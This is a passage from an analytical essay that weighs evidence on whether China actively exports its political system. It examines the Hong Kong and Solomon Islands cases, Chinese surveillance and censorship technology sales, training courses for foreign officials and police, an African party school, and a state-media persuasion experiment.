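Vietnam's recent experience seems to be only weak evidence against Pepinsky. Vietnam has greatly expanded its outposts in the South China Sea since 2021, and Beijing has reacted much more mildly than it has to Philippine supply boats, which could reflect favouritism towards a fellow communist state. But Vietnam has no alliance with the United States and tends to keep its disputes with China quiet, while the Philippines has a defence treaty with Washington and publishes videos of the clashes. The rammings of 2014 and the calm under Duterte also suggest that Beijing responds mainly to how each country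 handles the dispute.

Ideology still has some influence. Chinese and Vietnamese leaders have promised to work together against "colour revolutions", their term for popular uprisings that they blame on the West. The two countries' ruling parties also have channels for repairing relations, which Beijing doesn't have with Manila. Shared fears make cooperation on regime security easier, but they don't settle territorial disputes.

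Pepinsky and Weiss's argument is narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. Even if China doesn't choose its friends by their political systems, it may still want those friends to change. Pepinsky and Weiss offer much stronger evidence against an alliance of autocracies than against Chinese pressure on the press in a friendly democracy.

### Solomon Islands

The Solomon Islands, a Pacific democracy of fewer than a million people, switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019. China buys about half of its exports, mostly timber. In 2022 Prime Minister Manasseh Sogavare signed a security agreement with Beijing, and a leaked draft allowed him to ask for Chinese police and soldiers to restore order.

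Later that year parliament postponed the 2023 election to 2024. Sogavare said the country couldn't afford to hold it in the same year as the Pacific Games, for which China was building the main stadium. His critics thought he wanted more time in office. His party lost seats in the April 2024 election, and his foreign minister, Jeremiah Manele, replaced him.

China had helped an incumbent who was willing to weaken democratic limits on his power, but it did not visibly try to stop the election or overturn the result. This again looks like support given on request. The case is a weaker test than Mongolia, because Australia is a large donor and has its own police in the islands. An open Chinese attempt to end elections there would probably have driven the government back towards Australia.

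### Hong Kong's political system and what it implies

Hong Kong is the only place where Beijing has recently replaced a political system. When Britain returned the city to China in 1997, Beijing promised to leave the city's way of life unchanged for 50 years under "one country, two systems". Hong Kong never had full democracy, but it had independent courts, a lively press and opposition parties, and its voters directly elected half the legislature.

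Beijing mostly tolerated this for more than two decades. In 2019 a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland set off the largest protests in the city's history, and pro-democracy candidates then won control of 17 of its 18 district councils. In June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law made secession, subversion and collusion with foreign forces punishable by up to life in prison.

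In 2021 Beijing also cut the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and set up a committee to exclude candidates it considered unpatriotic. The police arrested most of the leading democrats, the newspaper Apple Daily closed, and the authorities later issued warrants for exiles. In November 2026 human rights organisations condemned the sentencing of Joshua Wong, one of the best-known protest leaders, in a statement that Freedom House published.

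Under the new system, Hong Kong still differs from the mainland in having its own currency, common-law courts and a mostly open internet. But nobody can now use an election to challenge the Party, and preventing that evidently mattered most to Beijing.

Hong Kong also weakens the argument that only American attention holds China back. Washington was watching closely in 2020, and Beijing went ahead even though the United States ended the city's special trade status and imposed sanctions on officials. However, China already had sovereignty, a garrison and the legal power to rewrite the city's constitution, so it could act without starting a war. Imposing the same changes on Mongolia would be far harder.

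Hong Kong's experience suggests that even if Beijing initially allowed Taiwan some autonomy after a takeover, it would end that autonomy once Taiwanese people used it to oppose the Party. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rated second freest country in Asia by Freedom House* (2026) puts Taiwan's Freedom House score at 93 out of 100, well above Mongolia's. Beijing has long offered Taiwan a version of the formula it used in Hong Kong, but its 2022 white paper on Taiwan dropped an earlier promise not to send troops or administrators to the island after unification. Unlike people in Hong Kong, who could never elect their leader, Taiwan's voters choose their own president, so the Party would have a much larger rival source of authority to remove.

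The same reasoning applies to other populated territory that China claims, such as the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, but not to Malaysia or Peru. Beijing justified its actions in Hong Kong by saying the city was part of China, and it acted after local opposition had directly challenged its rule there. It has no comparable claim in most of the world and faces no such challenge there.

Mongolia, like Hong Kong, once belonged to the Qing empire, but the People's Republic recognises it as an independent country. If Beijing ever revived a claim to Mongolia, Hong Kong's experience since 2020 would be a better guide to the country's future than its own 36 years of multiparty politics.

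## Separating supply from demand in surveillance technology exports

People who believe that China exports its political system often mention its sales of surveillance systems first. These systems operate in democracies as well as dictatorships, including many countries over which Beijing has little leverage. The sales are active promotion if Beijing presses the equipment on governments to change their politics, but they are much weaker evidence of what China wants if police chiefs are simply looking for cheap cameras.

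### What China sells and who pays for it

Cameras are the simplest product. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, report that one Chinese company, Hikvision, accounted for nearly a quarter of the world's surveillance cameras in 2019. Companies such as CloudWalk and SenseTime sell facial recognition software that can match people in the footage to a database.

The larger product is a platform that combines video, number plates, criminal records and other government databases for police to use in a command centre. Huawei calls its version a "Safe City". Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that at least 80 countries had adopted a Chinese platform of this kind between 2008 and 2019. She didn't count cities that had only bought cameras. Huawei claimed to have customers in more than 100 countries, but it had a commercial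 reason to exaggerate.

Other equipment controls the internet. The networks that Huawei builds generally include devices that inspect the content of traffic, a technique called deep packet inspection. These devices can block websites and the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get round censorship. Carter and Carter cite research that found Huawei's devices in 72 countries, at least 18 of which had used them for censorship.

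The Chinese state owns some of the sellers, including CEIEC, a defence electronics company that has worked on public security projects in several Latin American countries. Huawei is formally private but receives large subsidies, which help make its telecoms equipment up to 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors'. State banks also lend to buyers. In 2018 the Philippines agreed to buy a system of 12,000 cameras from Huawei and a Chinese construction company for 20.31 billion pesos, or about $400 million. The Export-Import Bank of China was to lend 19.11 billion pesos of that, about 94 per cent.

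Beijing and Chinese companies can gain from selling surveillance technology without caring about the buyer's politics. When CloudWalk made a deal with Zimbabwe, it stood to gain images of African faces to train its software. That could make the product easier to sell elsewhere, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In countries near China, surveillance equipment often arrives as part of measures to protect Chinese citizens and companies working on Belt and Road projects, according to American University's *Stopping the Spread*.

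### Push and pull

In an influential 2019 report, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called China "a major driver of AI surveillance worldwide". Over half of the countries where he found Chinese AI surveillance had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, and he suggested that Chinese loans might be subsidising repressive technology. The overlap is weak evidence by itself. Roughly half of the world's countries had joined by then, and more on some counts, so a similar overlap would have appeared even if membership had made no difference.

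Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas, found evidence for both supply and demand. Countries were more likely to adopt the platforms if they had high crime rates or mattered strategically to Beijing. A country's level of democracy made little difference, and the buyers included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. Democracies have ordinary reasons to buy the technology, which can reduce police workload and help solve crimes (Brookings 2022).

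Carter and Carter reached a similar result for Huawei alone, using 153 projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Countries with large populations and low incomes got more from Huawei, as expected of a company that sells cheap equipment and wants big markets. Regime type, natural resources and recent coup attempts made no clear difference. They conclude that demand mainly drives the trade. However, countries that already received Chinese aid also got more, and Beijing decides where that aid goes.

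The Philippine project shows how hard it can be to separate supply from demand. The government wanted to cut crime by 15 per cent and improve police response times by 25 per cent. Beijing offered a loan, and the two sides signed this agreement and 28 others during a visit by Xi. Philippine legislators then objected that Huawei might have to hand data to the Chinese state, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data. Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) argues that buyers have local aims but Beijing's promotion influences what they adopt. That seems right for the Philippines, where Beijing made the purchase easier but did not create the wish to reduce crime.

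### Counting 1,636 deals

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023, revised April 2025), Beraja, Kao and two other economists tried to measure the whole international trade in facial recognition AI.

The researchers started with the 1,300 sources in the bibliography of Feldstein's report and confirmed that 313 of them described real deals. They then searched the websites and news coverage of the companies in that report, and of the 2,878 surveillance companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. Software identified the seller, buyer and year, and research assistants checked each deal. This produced 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies. China sold to 83 of them and the United States to 57.

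The count includes only announced deals and weights them equally, regardless of size. The value is known for only about 5 per cent of the deals, and the median among those was about $22 million for both Chinese and other sellers. Beraja and colleagues also include sales between companies, on the grounds that many of these are government subcontracts.

China exports a great deal of everything, so a large number of surveillance deals might only reflect that. The study therefore compares surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as drones, robots and genomic products. If a country's "rate" is the share of possible buyers to which it sells a technology, the comparison is:

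(China's rate for surveillance AI − China's rate for other frontier technologies) − (other countries' rate for surveillance AI − other countries' rate for other frontier technologies) ≈ 47 percentage points

This estimate accounts for the size of the two economies and the distance between them. The comparison is rough because the customs categories used for the other technologies include goods such as steam turbines. But the result is so large that China almost certainly has an unusual advantage in this trade.

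The advantage probably comes from surveillance within China. In earlier work, the same economists found that Chinese police contracts gave companies access to government data, such as street camera footage, and that winning these contracts made companies more likely to export. By watching its own population, the Party helped create an industry that makes good surveillance products. That industry would look for foreign customers even if Beijing had no plan to spread its political system.

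The study's summary table gives the average number of deals per country over the whole period.

| | Weak democracies and autocracies | Strong democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with all sellers | 8.5 | 18.2 |
| Deals with Chinese sellers | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Deals with American sellers | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Deals with other sellers | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| China's share | about 26% | about 9% |

China's share of surveillance AI purchases is nearly three times as high among weak democracies and autocracies (2.2 / 8.5 ≈ 26 per cent) as among strong democracies (1.6 / 18.2 ≈ 9 per cent). Yet strong democracies, which are richer on average, bought more than twice as much in total, mostly from companies outside China. The share is more useful for finding out where autocrats get their equipment, while the total shows which governments buy the most.

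The difference in shares also exaggerates how much China favours autocracies. Sellers from other countries made 16.6 deals with the average strong democracy but only 6.3 with the average autocracy or weak democracy. If China had made 1.6 deals with each country in both groups, its share among autocracies and weak democracies would still have been about 20 per cent (1.6 / 7.9). About two thirds of the gap between 9 and 26 per cent therefore arises because other countries' sellers made fewer deals with autocracies and weak democracies.

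Some of China's tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies remains after the study accounts for wealth and distance. Relative to its exports of other frontier technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, although the 95 per cent range runs from about 2 to 42 points. The figure for the United States was close to zero. Greitens's finding differs partly because she looked only at whether a country had adopted a Chinese platform and did not compare surveillance with other technologies.

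American restraint doesn't explain much of the tilt towards autocracies. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have banned some of these sales, but Chinese exports already leaned that way before the first ban in 2018. Chinese aid doesn't explain the tilt either, because countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI. That is modest evidence against the idea that Beijing uses aid to push the technology. Hidden subsidies remain possible, and the economists say they can't test for this with their data.

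### Sales in years of unrest

Only one of the study's main results supports a causal reading. In autocracies and weak democracies, when political unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The estimates compare each country with itself over time and adjust for worldwide trends. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest began, which makes it more plausible that the unrest caused them. Imports of China's other frontier technologies didn't rise in the same way, and strong democracies didn't buy more surveillance AI from China when they had unrest.

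The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from almost zero to about 19 points when all the controls are included. The measure of unrest comes from GDELT, a database of events in the news, and includes coercion and investigations as well as protests, so a government that is already cracking down could raise its own score. The estimates for purchases from the United States are also positive, but too imprecise to show whether unrest leads governments to buy from China in particular.

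Even so, the timing suggests that demand matters. Governments worried about unrest buy surveillance tools, and China is a good place to buy them. Autocracies and weak democracies also imported more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure and construction did not change. Arms sales are better evidence of Beijing's policy than surveillance sales, because China's main arms exporters are state-owned and need official approval to sell abroad. Beijing evidently lets them sell to governments facing unrest.

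The study also found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections deteriorated more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. The election measure includes whether the opposition could run and whether the government harassed it. The result is a correlation, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They suggest that a government trying to tighten its control may both buy surveillance AI and weaken elections.

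Two other results support their caution. Purchases of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a decline of about the same size, though the estimate is less precise. When the economists looked only at Chinese "smart city" deals, which are the closest to a state surveillance system, the relationship was much smaller and they could not distinguish it from zero.

They also looked at which autocracies and weak democracies later became consolidated democracies. One of the 21 that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest did so, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. If the purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time. The gap is weak evidence that the technology keeps autocrats in power, but it is a reason to keep watching these countries.

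The paper's abstract suggests that China "may be exporting its surveillance state via trade in AI". Three of the four economists who wrote the paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, also wrote a commentary with a less cautious title, *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, which omits the "may".

### Whether the systems work

In 2020 Greitens described rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese platforms outside China as "thin to nonexistent". Companies advertised falls in crime in Kenya and Ecuador, while critics described political spying in Uganda, Zambia and Ecuador. Both could be right, since the police can use the same system to fight crime and for political spying.

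Carter and Carter have since provided better evidence on digital repression. They used countries without large Huawei transfers to predict what would have happened in each recipient country if it hadn't bought from Huawei, and compared this with what did happen. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns, social media monitoring and arrests for online posts all increased, by 10 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. In democracies they found no clear or consistent effect.

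A ruler who is planning a crackdown may buy Huawei equipment as part of the plan, in which case some of the extra repression would have happened anyway. Beraja and colleagues' finding about unrest makes this more likely. Carter and Carter reduce the problem by taking account of protests, earlier repression and coup attempts. They also show that Chinese aid, Chinese weapons and a general expansion of internet and telephone access didn't have the same effect. Their study is fairly good evidence that the equipment helps autocrats intensify the repression they already practise, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

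The difference between autocracies and democracies makes sense because courts and journalists in a democracy can limit how the government uses surveillance tools. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei transfers in the data. When its president quietly created a unit to collect confidential personal data from other government bodies, prosecutors raided his offices in 2020 and he closed the unit. A country without independent prosecutors would probably have kept it.

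Skill is another limit. In a 2021 book, Feldstein described several governments that had struggled to use the tools of digital repression they imported. Newer systems could make this easier. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), from Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security, contrasts older systems, which relied on human analysts with fragmented data, with AI that is meant to model the behaviour of entire populations and identify possible dissidents before they organise. If it worked, a poor dictatorship would need far fewer trained officers to watch its people. But this is still mostly a promise, and a system that wrongly labelled thousands of loyal citizens as threats would be of little use to a dictator.

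### The Geedge leak

Foreign sales of internet censorship equipment used to be hard to study because companies and governments kept the details secret. In September 2025 a leak exposed more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its founders include Fang Binxing, an architect of the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system. Peymann's *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries* lists Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Myanmar as apparent customers.

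Geedge's main product filters and slows internet traffic, blocks VPNs and can cut off access altogether. In Myanmar, equipment at the country's main internet exchange points can reportedly monitor up to 81 million connections at once. The blocking seems to work, at least for a time. Access to Psiphon, a tool for getting round censorship, was "highly limited" in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025, according to measurements summarised by Lantern, which makes a similar tool.

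Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes the campaign group InterSecLab's finding that Geedge employees manage the system for customers remotely from China. Geedge also shared data on its foreign customers' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that the company can test new features in China, then send them to foreign governments through software updates.

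Some analysts see a political project in these sales. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* treats the leak as much firmer evidence that the Party is trying to export digital authoritarianism than earlier signs, which were mostly circumstantial. The links to a state laboratory make it hard to believe that Beijing is unaware of the business, and it could stop the sales if it wanted to. Beijing is therefore at least content for other governments to censor the internet with Chinese tools.

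The leak is weaker evidence that Beijing makes other governments want to censor. The Jamestown Foundation's article notes that Geedge's foreign customers already had long records of surveillance and censorship. Pakistan had used equipment from Sandvine, a company founded in Canada. When Sandvine left in 2023, Geedge took over and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's hardware. Pakistan's government wanted a national firewall and was willing to buy it from either company.

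*China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025), a months-long investigation by Follow the Money with other newsrooms and human rights groups, found that several European companies also had a part in Geedge's business. One of them, the French defence company Thales, said its product had nothing to do with the surveillance function and that Geedge's software didn't depend on the product.

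### Huawei staff in Uganda and Zambia

The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed allegation that Chinese employees personally helped a government spy on its opponents. In 2018 Ugandan intelligence officers had orders to intercept the messages of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin, 2019) reports that the officers spent days trying and failing to break into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware, then asked for help from Huawei employees who worked in the same office at police headquarters.

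With that help, the officers reportedly got into a WhatsApp group, and the police arrested Wine and dozens of his supporters. The spyware came from an Israeli company, according to Legalbrief's *Huawei accused of assisting with state surveillance*. In Zambia, the Journal reported, Huawei technicians helped the government access the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and the police then tracked and arrested them.

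Huawei rejected the allegations completely, saying it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities" and had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" to do what the article described. It added that an internal investigation had cleared the company and its employees. Uganda and Zambia also denied the report, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*.

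The Journal relied on senior security officials who said they had worked directly with the Huawei staff. They were in a position to know, but the article doesn't name them, so outsiders can't easily check their accounts. Huawei and the two governments had reason to deny the story whether or not it was true. The story's details make it more credible than a general accusation, but it remains an allegation.

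Even if the story is true, it is a poor example of Beijing spreading its political system. According to Celfocus' *Huawei Staff Help Governments to Spy on People*, the Ugandan officers asked for help after their own attempt failed, and the Journal found no direct link to the Chinese government or to Huawei's executives. The technicians may just have been helping an important customer. Such help also did not guarantee that a ruler stayed in power, as Zambia's president lost the 2021 election and left office.

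### Which outcome the sales fit

Support on request best fits the repressive part of this trade. Governments buy more when they face unrest, Geedge's customers already censored the internet, and the Ugandan police reportedly asked for help. Chinese state banks make some purchases easier, and Beijing lets companies sell to rulers who are likely to misuse the equipment. Many other sales fit none of the five outcomes. If a German city buys a platform to manage traffic and emergency calls, China gains a customer and perhaps some data, but no ruler has asked for help staying in power.

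Greitens would rather measure what the systems do in different countries than guess at Beijing's intentions. Forecasters still have to estimate those intentions, and the sales help only modestly. China would sell surveillance systems to autocrats whether it wanted to make the world more autocratic or only wanted money and influence.

Chinese companies sell to strong democracies, and China's Export-Import Bank offered to finance most of a camera system for the Philippines, whose legislators were free to attack the deal in public. It would be much stronger evidence of active promotion if Beijing turned away democratic customers or reserved its subsidies for rulers who copy Chinese institutions, but it does neither as a general policy. Prices and loan terms are often secret, though, so Beijing could be quietly favoring autocrats without outsiders having noticed.

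None of the deals described here clearly fits Beckley and Brands's prediction that Beijing will push surveillance equipment on governments that don't want it. Chinese officials do promote the technology, and the National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* warns that AI surveillance could strengthen a wider Chinese effort to export authoritarian models of government. The next section covers Beijing's police training and political courses, which are a better place to look for such an effort because they involve teaching officials how to govern as well as selling them equipment.

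Support on request also depends on the buyer having other suppliers to turn to. Pakistan replaced a Western supplier with China's Geedge, and today it could probably replace Geedge if the two fell out. If Chinese systems became far better than any alternative, a government that relied on them to control its population would find it much harder to switch. Beijing could then use remote management and software updates to punish a disobedient customer, even if both sides had originally treated the purchase as ordinary business.

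## Assessing Chinese efforts to teach and promote its system abroad

Beijing chooses what to teach in its courses for foreign officials and often chooses the students. If it is actively promoting its political system, one would expect its teachers to tell foreigners to adopt parts of it, including foreigners who haven't asked for such advice.

Much of China's teaching abroad stops short of promoting its political system. A lesson on dispersing a crowd passes on a technique that an elected government could also use, while a lesson that the ruling party should stand above the courts recommends a feature of the Chinese system. Both may help a dictator, but only the second is strong evidence of active promotion.

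### Sharp power

The best-known label for this kind of Chinese influence comes from *Sharp Power* (2017), a report by the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds to support democracy abroad. The Endowment and three think tanks catalogued Chinese and Russian activity in the media, universities, cultural life and policy institutes of Argentina, Peru, Poland and Slovakia. The Endowment's Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig argued that this activity relied on manipulation and distraction, though many people had called it soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for influence through attraction. For example, a state project might pose as an independent news outlet, or Beijing might teach foreign scholars and journalists which subjects to avoid. Walker and Ludwig called this sharp power because it "pierces, penetrates, or perforates" the politics and media of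 the target country.

Nye accepted the idea of sharp power and, in Asia Times (2018), tried to distinguish it from soft power by its lack of openness. He counted Xinhua's broadcasts abroad under its own name as soft power, but not China Radio International's secret backing of 33 foreign radio stations. In Majalla's *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, he conceded that the line can be hard to see, since all persuasion involves choosing what to emphasise.

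An article from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy objects that the term lumps ordinary diplomacy together with coercion. It quotes supporters of the term, who accept that some Chinese and Russian activities, such as Chinese New Year celebrations, look like normal public diplomacy but say that the two countries' political systems colour everything they do. On that reasoning, a New Year party is malign at a Chinese embassy but harmless at Singapore's. This is a serious problem for forecasters, because if China's system makes all its conduct abroad sinister by definition, none of that conduct can help to show whether its aims are limited. Nye's test avoids the problem because a Chinese activity can pass it.

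*Sharp Power* is also weaker evidence of an exported system than its reputation suggests. It describes Russia as trying to make democracy look less attractive, but China as mainly hiding its own policies and silencing the Party's critics. That is protecting the regime abroad. (The term has since largely gone out of favour, according to an interviewer at the Kellogg Institute, who thinks the conduct it describes has become more common.)

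Walker and Ludwig also thought that neither government was mainly trying to persuade anyone. China's training courses are hard to reconcile with that.

### What foreign officials learn

China has run courses for officials from developing countries since 1981, at first with the United Nations Development Programme and on its own since 1998. It reports training 120,000 people between 1981 and 2009 and more than 200,000 between 2013 and 2018, so the yearly average rose from about 4,000 to about 33,000.

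Niva Yau's 2024 report for the Atlantic Council, *A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, is the most detailed study of what these courses contain. Yau obtained 1,691 files from China's commerce ministry describing 795 courses in 2021 and 2022, apparently all online because of the pandemic. The courses had 21,123 participants in total. A typical course lasted two or three weeks and had places for 25 people.

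Using her own categories, Yau labelled about 25 per cent of the courses "clearly authoritarian", meaning they included explicit lessons on practices that liberal democracies widely regard as violating personal freedom, such as state control of the media. She labelled another 10 per cent "potentially authoritarian", for example because they taught technology that a government could use to spy on people. Most of the rest covered infrastructure, natural resources or subjects such as pest control and soybeans.

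The 25 per cent could include courses that did not urge one-party rule, such as one on managing the press in which the lecturer only described how China does it. The figure also leaves out a good deal of political promotion because, according to Yau, courses on every subject credited China's success to the Party. Even those on beekeeping and bamboo forestry opened with a briefing on recent Party meetings.

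Two of the milder courses were a seminar on satellite navigation, which listed ten topics, and one on port management for Central and Eastern European countries, which listed fifteen. In each, at least two or three topics were unrelated to the subject and covered China's economic reforms, its fight against poverty and its handling of Covid-19. Political advertising therefore made up perhaps 13 to 30 per cent of the listed topics. Governments often use courses for foreigners to praise their own institutions, so this is weak evidence of a plan to change how the visitors' countries are governed. VOA notes that the United States also trains foreign parties in its model of government, through the National Endowment for Democracy.

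Yau had no access to the lectures, so she researched the lecturers. One teacher on the ports course, Ding Yifan, had argued in a 2017 online lecture that elections waste resources and that people sometimes need strong leaders to show them the way. But he defended one-party rule for China, which he thought would fall into civil war under competing parties because it has so many peoples and cultures. That argument gives a Czech port official no reason to want one-party rule at home, and the 2017 lecture doesn't show what Ding said in the ports course.

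A ministry document reported by Seed Daily is more revealing. It lists expanding "the international influence" of China's governance system among the aims of a seminar for presidential advisers and cabinet-level officials. The ministry was describing its own purpose, and it chose an audience that could change how a country is run. That aim is hard to reconcile with Xi's 2017 promise not to export the Chinese model, unless "influence" means only admiration.

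The way China recruits participants for the courses also points to active promotion. Beijing plans the courses centrally and sets regional quotas, then its embassies choose whom to invite about three months in advance. China would not need to take this much initiative if it were only responding to requests for support. However, many courses follow agreements with the other government, and they also give China useful intelligence, which is a reason to run them even if the lectures influence no one. Most require participants to submit a report beforehand on their country's work in the field and its foreign partners.

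Yau told RFE/RL that the files were "real evidence" for what experts increasingly believed about Beijing's plans. The files are fairly good evidence that Beijing spends money to persuade foreign officials that Party control makes a country rich. But they don't show that Beijing rewards governments for adopting such control or punishes them for refusing, so if this is active promotion, it is mild.

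### The party school in Tanzania

In 1985 Deng Xiaoping told Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, that if China's reforms succeeded they could offer developing countries some experience. A school outside Dar es Salaam, named after Nyerere, now teaches some of that experience. It serves the ruling parties of Tanzania, South Africa, Mozambique, Zimbabwe, Angola and Namibia, all of which have governed since independence or, in South Africa, since the end of apartheid. Nyabiage reports in *China's political party school in Africa takes first students from 6 countries* that 120 party members attended the first session in 2022. Xi sent them a message about exchanging experience in governance.

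Axios and the Danish newspaper Politiken, the first Western news outlets to visit the school, reported that teachers from Beijing tell African politicians there that the ruling party should sit above the government and the courts. This reported advice is the strongest evidence in this section that China urges others to adopt its system. In South Africa, where the courts can overrule the government, following the advice would mean abandoning the constitution.

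The six African parties that run a cadre school in Tanzania wanted the school themselves. Wurl (2026) spent five weeks in Tanzania in 2023, visiting the school and interviewing participants and administrators for *China in the Classroom of an African Cadre School*. She found that the parties had approached the Chinese Communist Party because their younger members lacked a coherent ideology and knew too little about the independence struggle. China gave $40 million for the buildings. The parties choose the students, pay about $700 for each to attend a workshop, and develop most of the curriculum. They are losing popularity, and the school is meant to help them keep power.

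*China Escalates Its Political Party Training in Africa*, from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, says that many African ruling parties find party supremacy the most attractive feature of China's system. Chinese teachers may therefore be teaching these politicians what they already wanted to learn. The training would be stronger evidence that Beijing is promoting its system if it had taught the same lesson to parties that wanted independent courts.

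China's role has grown since Wurl's visit. The school now offers master's degrees and doctorates with Renmin University in Beijing, and in May 2026 it opened a research centre on Xi Jinping's political thought. Wurl also counted 102 articles in eight issues of the school's magazine, of which the Chinese Communist Party had contributed 21. Some Chinese contributions went beyond boasting about China's growth and addressed how African countries should be governed, presenting democracy "with Chinese characteristics" as better suited to Africa than Western multiparty democracy.

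The school is best described as support given on request, which Beijing also uses to actively promote its system. The Chinese embassy in Washington told VOA that China does not impose its will on Africa and is ready to work with parties from all countries. The first claim seems right about the school, since nobody forced the six parties to build it. The second is less convincing because the school brings together only ruling parties. If Beijing wanted only friendly relations after the next election, it would have a reason to train opposition parties too.

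### Training foreign police

Police training is easier to count than political persuasion. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, documents 863 courses and other training events for police from 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The yearly number rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, then fell sharply during the pandemic. Xi has made the training a visible part of his Global Security Initiative and has used several summits to offer training places.

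Most of the training looks like ordinary police work. The largest group, 246 events, covers general skills. Another 172 deal with crime, and more than half of those concern drugs. Only 53 events, about 6 per cent, fall under public order and regime security. This category includes riot control and protecting leaders, but also a few courses on natural disasters and epidemics.

The 6 per cent is probably too low. Course descriptions are often vague, and courses listed under other headings can include repressive lessons. Three courses for Cuba's Black Berets, a force notorious for suppressing dissent, are classed as tactical training. A 2024 counterterrorism course for Pakistani police covered China's "preventive" campaign in Xinjiang and how well it had worked. Chinese organisers also have reason to hide such material. In 2022 an instructor at Xinjiang's police college warned that hostile foreigners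 could exploit sensitive lessons, and suggested requiring trainees to keep them confidential. Greitens and colleagues could verify only 12,024 trainees in total, while two Chinese police academics claimed more than 15,000 by early 2017.

Nearly every course starts with an introduction to China and its police system, and trainees often receive a book of Xi's speeches. Fewer courses mention teaching Xi's political thought. One Chinese article says the work abroad exports China's "law enforcement concepts", though others put more emphasis on improving the image of China's police.

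China also has practical reasons to train foreign police. It wants them to catch fugitives and online scammers and to protect pipelines and railways that Chinese companies have built. The Strauss Center's *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* counts at least 205 police and security agreements since 2006 and finds that they focus on problems such as drugs, terrorism and cross-border crime. Training is most common in countries near China, as one would expect if border security were a leading motive.

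Recipients of Chinese training include democracies and dictatorships. China trained hundreds of members of the Central African Republic's presidential guard in firearms, interrogation and protecting leaders, but it also trained presidential guards in the Philippines. A bodyguard can protect an elected president as well as a dictator, so this training passes on techniques without obviously requiring one-party rule. This is consistent with China supporting governments on request, although Beijing also makes public offers, and the idea doesn't always come from the ruler.

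In 2025, Chinese police advisers spent 190 days in Solomon Islands, a small democracy, visiting more than 70 communities and 20 schools. They promoted the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method that uses local residents to watch for trouble and settle it before it spreads. Chinese sources described the aim as integrating "Chinese governance wisdom" with local practice. The government had let the advisers in, but they took a Chinese method of social control directly to villagers and schoolchildren. This is active promotion of one feature of China's system, though not of one-party rule. It is unclear how much of the method villagers adopted, and official accounts of such tours are unlikely to include failures.

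### Chinese videos in 19 countries

China's state media can reach people beyond the officials who attend its courses. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (American Journal of Political Science, 2025), Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly and five co-authors tested whether state media could make China's system more popular. They first released the results in 2022.

To choose typical videos, the researchers collected 19,791 segments from CGTN, China's international broadcaster, and 1,117 videos from an American State Department platform. They then randomly assigned 6,276 people in 19 countries on six continents, including Kenya, Mexico, India, Saudi Arabia and Britain, to four groups. Each person watched two videos and then said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American style of political system in their own country.

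SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?* gives the results for the control group and the group that watched Chinese videos. The other two figures in the table are calculated from the changes it reports.

| Videos watched | Share preferring China's political system to America's |
|---|---|
| Two nature videos (control group) | 16% |
| Two Chinese government videos | 54% |
| Two American government videos | about 8% |
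| One Chinese and one American | about 22% |

A rise of 38 percentage points is very large for two short videos. The Chinese videos showed competent leaders and growth in China, and disorder in the West. They worked by convincing viewers that China's government performs well, but did not persuade them that China is a democracy. The effect was strongest in Africa and Latin America.

The percentages make the change look bigger than it was. People answered on a six-point scale, according to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*, and in the published study the average respondent moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. The percentages count anyone who crossed the midpoint as having switched preference, even if they moved only slightly.

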